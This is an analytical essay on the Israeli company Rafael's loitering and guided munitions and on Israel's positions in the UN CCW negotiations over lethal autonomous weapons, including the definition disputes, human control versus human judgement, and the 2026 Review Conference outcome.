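Rafael presented the L-SPIKE 4X in Washington in October 2025 and the rest of the L-SPIKE family in November. The 4X is a jet-powered missile that can reach a target 40 km away in five minutes or stay in the air for up to 25 minutes. Rafael's announcement, published in EDR Magazine as *Rafael to Unveil L-SPIKE 4X launched effect at AUSA 2025* (2025), lists automatic target recognition (ATR) among the missile's functions but emphasises "man-in-the-loop control". One operator can supervise up to four missiles at once "while retaining human decision authority". Greenberg (2025), in *Rafael pitches loitering Spike variant for US Army ‘Launched Effects’*, reported this as the manufacturer's claim.

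The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), Gerald Mako's legal analysis of the Israeli arms industry, describes the procedure more fully. The operator watches video from the missile, identifies the target and authorises the final dive. If the missile works that way, a person has to order each attack. Even so, if all four missiles found likely targets within the same minute, the operator would have an average of only 15 seconds for each. But the operator can let a loitering missile circle while taking a closer look, an option an Iron Dome crew facing a rocket does not have.

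Mako objects that nothing else in the design enforces the law. The missile has no built-in threshold for distinguishing civilians from fighters or for judging whether the expected harm is excessive, so both judgements depend on the operator and the data link. Jamming, haste and crowded streets make both less reliable, and a foreign buyer may train its operators differently. Mako also finds that Israeli companies generally promise a person in the loop without specifying how much that person must do. A built-in threshold might not be better, though, because someone would have to program a judgement about proportionality that campaigners think no machine can make.

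The smaller L-SPIKE 1x is an upgrade of Rafael's earlier Spike Firefly. It weighs 2.2 kg, fits in a soldier's backpack and flies up to 5 km. Its 420-gram warhead scatters fragments in every direction, which makes it better suited to attacking people than tanks. Rafael (2025) lists target tracking and AI-based prediction of a target's movement among the weapon's features, but not ATR. Tracking software can follow a person an operator has selected even if it cannot find that person on its own. In its announcement of the 1x, Rafael does not say who authorises an attack.

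An automated news monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, labelled the launch of L-SPIKE an "AI hazard", but the label carries little weight as an independent warning. The monitor collects and classifies news about AI. OECD's *Rafael Unveils AI-Enabled Loitering Missiles with Autonomous Targeting* justifies the label on the grounds that AI in such weapons could plausibly lead to death or injury. It reports no actual harm, and the same reasoning would cover almost any weapon that uses AI. The software also classified four Israeli news reports of the launch, all from the same day, three as hazards and one as an "incident". The OECD states that the monitor's output does not represent its official views.

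### The AnyVision venture

Rafael has also worked on software that recognises people. It owned half of SightX, a joint venture with the Israeli facial recognition company AnyVision. In January 2021, Biometric Update's *Biometrics planned for AnyVision JV's first drones for military use* reported a demonstration of small drones and a dog-like robot for foreign buyers. The machines were meant to map a building and detect whether the people inside were armed. The companies said the software would also distinguish civilians from militants, and they planned to add facial recognition later.

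The report describes these machines as scouts that would spare soldiers from entering dangerous buildings. The machines would not fire, but soldiers might shoot based on the software's output. A camera may be able to detect a rifle, but the person holding it could be a guard or a frightened householder rather than a fighter, and a militant may have put his down. Facial recognition could match a face to a list of wanted people, but the result would depend on who compiled the list and how.

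The objections Biometric Update reported were about autonomous weapons in general. A student conference hosted by Human Rights Watch's Tokyo office had called for regulation, and an article about it in a student newspaper pointed to facial recognition's errors with gender and ethnic minorities. Those errors would be dangerous in a system that helped soldiers decide whom to shoot, but they do not show how well SightX's software worked.

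### PAX's rating of Rafael

*Slippery Slope*, published in November 2019, rated Rafael a company of "high concern". Slijper selected 50 arms producers, some for their size and others for their work on relevant weapons. He asked each whether it was developing lethal autonomous weapons or key components, and whether it had a policy to avoid contributing to them. Eleven responded, and eight of those answered the questions.

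Slijper then ranked the companies on three criteria:

- whether the company was developing technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons;
- whether it worked on increasingly autonomous weapons;
- whether it had committed itself to not contributing to the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

Four companies were rated "best practice", 16 "medium concern" and 30 "high concern". The entry for Rafael lists SPICE, the Orbiter K loitering munitions and Sentry Tech, and records no policy or statement. The other large Israeli companies, Elbit and Israel Aerospace Industries, received the same rating as Rafael. Elbit had replied that it could not go beyond its published information, and Israel Aerospace Industries had declined to take part.

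Slijper rated a company "high concern" if it worked on relevant technology and gave no meaningful reply. The rating is therefore fair evidence that Rafael worked on relevant weapons and had not publicly explained what limits it would set, but it does not measure how autonomous those weapons were. Slijper used public material and expressly drew no conclusions about the products' actual levels of autonomy and human control.

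The Italian company Leonardo shows how much a reply could matter. Slijper listed Dual-Mode Brimstone among its products because it part-owns the missile maker MBDA. Brimstone was the only guided weapon in service that Boulanin and Verbruggen had found able to select its own targets. Leonardo still received a "best practice" rating because it had explained its commitment to human supervision. Rafael's SPICE-250, with its data link, arguably gave a crew more control than Brimstone did.

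It is reasonable to count silence against a company, because outsiders cannot inspect its software and a public commitment gives employees, customers and journalists a standard to hold it to. QinetiQ, a British company, told PAX that its policy prohibited developing any system that could fire a weapon without human intervention. Such a promise might have been hard to reconcile with Rafael's own description of the SPICE-250 as having an option to home in autonomously.

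Rafael's 2025 statement about "human decision authority" partly meets what PAX wanted, but it describes one missile and does not bind the company when it designs the next. Slijper had also noticed that arms makers once advertised autonomy and began to mention a "human in the loop" as the public debate grew. Accounts of the SPICE-250 changed similarly. Rafael stressed autonomous strikes in 2019, while The Jerusalem Post described the bomb in 2026 as controlled by a navigator. Hughes had already mentioned the two-way data link when Rafael was still adding ATR, so the new description does not show that Rafael had given crews more control.

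## Israel's position in the UN talks and the dispute over human control

Rafael's descriptions of the SPICE-250 do not make clear whether a pilot gives the bomb a particular launcher to hit or only the category "launcher". Israeli diplomats in Geneva have argued that this difference determines whether a weapon is a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). They have also argued that LAWS need no new law, because people exercise judgement over them long before an attack.

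### Israel's statements since 2019

Israel set out its legal position most fully in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It wrote that existing humanitarian law applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons and is sufficient for any future use of them. It argued that ideas such as control, predictability and reliability may help an army obey the law's primary rules, such as bans on particular weapons and rules on targeting, but are not rules themselves. It also said that international law does not require "human control".

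Israel prefers the term "human judgement", which Asaf Segev, an official in the foreign ministry's arms control department, explained to the GGE in March 2019. In *Human Element in the use of lethal force*, Segev (2019) said that people exercise judgement when they develop, program, test, legally review and approve a weapon, and again when they plan an operation and deploy the weapon. The person who decides to use the weapon is responsible for using it lawfully and, if they think it necessary, should confine it to a certain area or limited time.

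Israel also claims that autonomy has humanitarian benefits. In *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, a statement to the treaty's parties later in 2019, the diplomat Maayan suggested that LAWS might aim more precisely, cause less collateral damage and reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians. The 2024 submission repeats the general claim, but neither document gives examples or data.

In its 2024 submission, Israel praised the CCW for its legal, military and technical expertise and warned that initiatives elsewhere could fragment the work. The CCW also gives Israel a veto, but many states that want a treaty prefer to work there too. Brazil and South Africa said so in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the conference's preparatory committee. Singapore added that a treaty would hardly be effective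 without the states that develop and operate these weapons. States disagree over what the CCW should produce. Brazil rejected another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate, while Israel offered to continue "the constructive discussion".

These positions hardly changed in seven years, but how Israel described the weapons did. Maayan said LAWS "do not yet exist" and opposed giving the group 30 days of meetings. Yet Boulanin and Verbruggen had found four loitering munitions that could attack autonomously, all of them Israeli and already in service. Maayan's statement could be true only under a narrow definition of LAWS. By August 2026 Israel was negotiating the definition phrase by phrase.

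Israel also joined the consensus on the GGE's report of 4 September 2026. According to In den Bosch, the group's chair, the report includes a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. This looks like a concession, though probably a small one, from a government that had denied any such requirement in 2024. The report is not binding, and Israel stressed afterwards that it did not prejudge the nature of any agreement. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the wording on control and human judgement sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

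### What Israel wanted in the definition

The chair's draft described LAWS as weapons and "functionally integrated" components that "can" identify, select and engage a target when the GGE's last session opened on 31 August 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening meeting, records three changes that Israel requested. The group adopted its final wording four days after the session opened.

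| Subject | Wording Israel requested | Wording the group adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "with lethal force" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Purpose or ability | "designed to" | "capable of" |
| Parts of the system | "integral technological components" | components "operating together" |

Israel largely won on lethality, with support from the United States, Russia, China and India. Norway had objected that if the definition depended on someone dying, nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until it had been fired. The words "capable of" in the adopted wording partly address this objection, because a weapon can be capable of killing before anyone uses it. Israel can also reasonably argue that the wording excludes Iron Dome and Trophy, since destroying a rocket or missile does not normally kill anyone.

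Israel wanted the definition to include the phrase "designed to", but did not succeed. It argued that design shows what a weapon is for and that earlier CCW protocols use similar language. Earlier in the meeting, Switzerland had cautioned that the phrase would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. Norway had pointed out that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect rather than specifically to kill people, so the phrase might limit the definition to anti-personnel weapons. The phrase would also have made manufacturers' descriptions more important, and Rafael's descriptions of the SPICE-250 have varied.

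The new wording on components, "operating together", may be worse for Israel than the phrase it criticised, "functionally integrated". Israel feared that the old phrase would bring in outside sources of information that are not part of the weapon. Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, thinks it excluded them, because it covered only components that a weapon needs in order to work. It therefore left out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. "Operating together" could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere checks it and a third unit fires. The chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing.

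### A target or a type of target

The draft also said a system would not be a LAWS if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". Israel considered this exclusion an essential safeguard and said everyone agreed that a weapon is not a LAWS when a person selects its target. But it accepted that a weapon is a LAWS when a person sets only the characteristics of potential targets and the weapon finds and attacks something that matches them.

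Other delegations worried that the word "group" would undo that distinction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, warned that a state could treat "tanks in general" as a group of targets. A weapon that chose which tank to destroy would then fall outside the definition. Pakistan argued that armies usually define groups by their characteristics, so the exclusion could cover the weapons that had led states to start the talks. Both preferred wording that required each target in the group to be specific.

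Brazil thought even that exclusion would exempt loitering munitions too easily. If an operator assigns a drone a specific target and the drone searches for hours or days, the situation may have changed completely by the time it attacks. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack.

Under Israel's test, a SPICE-250 is not a LAWS if a pilot assigns it to one particular launcher, but it probably would be if the pilot entered only "launcher" and an area, and the software chose among the launchers it found there. Israel did not apply the test to the SPICE-250 or any other product. Although Israel opposes new rules, it accepts that some weapons are LAWS even when a person directs them at a type of target. How much control the law should require over these weapons remains in dispute.

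### Judgement beforehand or control of the attack

Israel's statements amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanitarian law sets standards that attacks must meet, such as distinguishing civilians from fighters, but does not prescribe human control as the method.
2. A weapon operates as people have designed and programmed it to operate.
3. Before using the weapon, a commander can know enough about it and about the target area to judge whether the attack will be lawful, and can limit the area or time if necessary.
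4. People can therefore exercise the judgement that the law requires even if nobody selects the particular object the weapon hits.

The third premise, which is mostly implicit, is the one that supporters of human control over each attack reject. They argue that the lawfulness of an attack depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes, that this can change after launch, and that only a person can make the necessary judgement. Cuba took this position on 31 August, saying that choosing a target during planning does not guarantee meaningful control over the later selection and attack, especially in changing surroundings.

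Israel's 2024 submission objected to judging lethal autonomous weapons systems by their capabilities alone, without considering where and how an army intends to use them. Israel concludes from this that a general legal requirement of human control would be a mistake. Its opponents agree that circumstances matter, but they conclude that someone has to assess those circumstances at the time of the attack.

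Suppose a commander orders a bomb to destroy any missile launcher in a square two kilometres wide. Engineers have tested the software on similar ground, lawyers have approved the weapon, and drone photographs taken an hour earlier show no civilians in the area. The bomb finds a launcher and hits it. People exercised judgement by Israel's standard when they tested the bomb, reviewed it and chose the area, but under the stricter standard nobody controlled the attack, because nobody looked at the launcher before the bomb hit it.

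A last look would add little if the square is empty desert and the bomb arrives within five minutes. But at the edge of a village, a family may have parked beside the launcher since the drone passed. Software trained to find launchers might not detect the car or respond correctly, while a navigator watching the bomb's camera could abort the strike. The old photograph would be almost useless if the commander instead sent a loitering munition to search the village for six hours.

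Israel's standard does not permit every such attack, because a commander who cannot predict the effects well enough has to set tighter limits or choose another weapon. Its weakness is that Segev left those limits to the judgement of the same commander who wants to make the attack. The stricter standard has a practical drawback, because an enemy could stop an attack by jamming the link between the crew and the bomb. Turkey raised a similar concern on 31 August, arguing that some systems need limited autonomy to complete a mission when communications fail.

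### The campaign's reply

Campaigners ask for less than the stricter standard might suggest. In a statement to the GGE on 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep four parts of the draft's paragraph on control:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the use of the weapon is legal and ethical;
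- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of attacks;
- an assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets or mission;
- the ability to deactivate the weapon.

None of these requires a person to approve each strike. A commander could set the limits in the second item before launch, and those limits include the two that Segev mentioned. Israel and Human Rights Watch therefore disagree less about methods of control than about whether the law should require them. Under Human Rights Watch's list, the commander in the launcher example would have to set limits and use a bomb that somebody could still stop. A SPICE-250 might qualify as long as its data link worked.

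In its January 2026 statement, Human Rights Watch accepted "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as an alternative to "meaningful human control" and said the substance mattered more than the term. But it objected that the chair had deleted a requirement for LAWS to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which it considered essential to making control meaningful.

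The best objection to Israel's argument seems to be that judgement exercised during design and testing can govern a later attack only if the weapon behaves as its testers expected. Yet in its 2024 submission, Israel warned against treating predictability and reliability as legal rules. Ukraine, a country at war, said during the group's final session that any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. Israel could answer that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a wildly unpredictable weapon would be unlawful anyway. But each government would still decide how much unpredictability to accept in less extreme cases.

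States restored some of this language in later drafts and then removed it. Brazil, Norway and Ireland complained to the preparatory committee that the adopted report did not mention predictability, reliability and traceability. Norway also regretted the removal of language on human authorisation for important changes to a mission or its targets, which was Docherty's third item. Austria blamed last-minute changes by "a few delegations" but did not name them, so these omissions are not evidence against Israel in particular.

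The final report also dropped the draft's provision on reviewing weapons again after they are modified. This affects Israel's own argument, because in 2019 Maayan called legal reviews of weapons an important form of human input. A second review would matter for changes like Rafael's addition of target recognition to the SPICE-250.

### Habsora and approval as a formality

Both standards assume that a person who selects a target has exercised judgement. Habsora, or "the Gospel", gives some reason to doubt this. The Israeli military has used this software in Gaza to recommend targets and says that it can use AI to extract intelligence rapidly and automatically. In *Use of automated targeting system in Gaza*, Stop Killer Robots acknowledges that Habsora is not an autonomous weapon but is concerned that officers may come to rely on its recommendations without understanding how it produced them.

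Such a program might recommend a building, and an officer with a minute to decide might approve it and send a bomb to those coordinates. Israel would not count the bomb as a LAWS, because the officer has determined a specific target. Yet the officer may know less about the building than the commander in the earlier example knew about the two-kilometre square.

The campaign's statement gives no figures for how long officers spent on each target or how many recommendations they rejected, so it is better support for a warning about Habsora than for a finding about how the army used it. The campaign does not name the developer, and nothing in its account connects Habsora with Rafael. The case is relevant to the Israeli government's argument about judgement rather than to the company's weapons.

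### Rafael's products in the talks

Diplomats in Geneva mostly discuss classes of weapons. At the opening meeting on 31 August 2026, Brazil spoke of loitering munitions, China of missiles, and Norway of close-in defensive guns and "fire-and-forget" munitions, which need no guidance from their crew after launch. Nobody named Iron Dome, Trophy, the SPICE-250 or any other Rafael product there or in the preparatory committee's debate on LAWS the following week. The GGE met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, so a delegate may have named one at another meeting. But the public link between Rafael and LAWS comes mainly from researchers, journalists and campaigners.

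The rules of the meetings discourage examples of how a state has used a particular weapon. The chair asked delegations to avoid political statements unrelated to the text. Russia said that it would withdraw its agreement to the rules of procedure if non-governmental organisations "politicised" the work or accused any state that had joined the treaty. A campaigner who discussed how Israel had used a particular bomb could have put the campaign's access to the meetings at risk.

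Norway explained how delegations can discuss classes of weapons when they have existing products in mind. It said some delegations wanted the definition of lethal autonomous weapons to leave out, as far as possible, weapons already in service that had caused little controversy. Norway would have included them, because including a weapon in the definition does not prohibit it.

### The vote and the Review Conference

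On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. Israel voted against it, as did the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea, while 163 states voted in favour and nine abstained (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Israel had cooperated on the GGE's report eight weeks earlier, so its vote shows opposition to negotiations rather than to any discussion of the subject.

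The Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide on that next step. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

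The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. States agreed to continue working on new rules until 2028 but left open whether those rules would be binding. The agreement kept Schialer's deadline but not his commitment to a protocol. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules. The newspaper's headline on the page misstated this as opposition to the talks themselves.

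Reuters attributed the weakening of the outcome mainly to Russia. In The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*, Reut Goldman also cites Reuters on Russian procedural objections that complicated the negotiations. An unnamed diplomat blamed "the military powers" more generally. Israel was one of the states that resisted committing to a treaty, but these accounts do not identify it as their leader. Because the CCW decides by consensus, Israel could have blocked the new mandate, but it did not.
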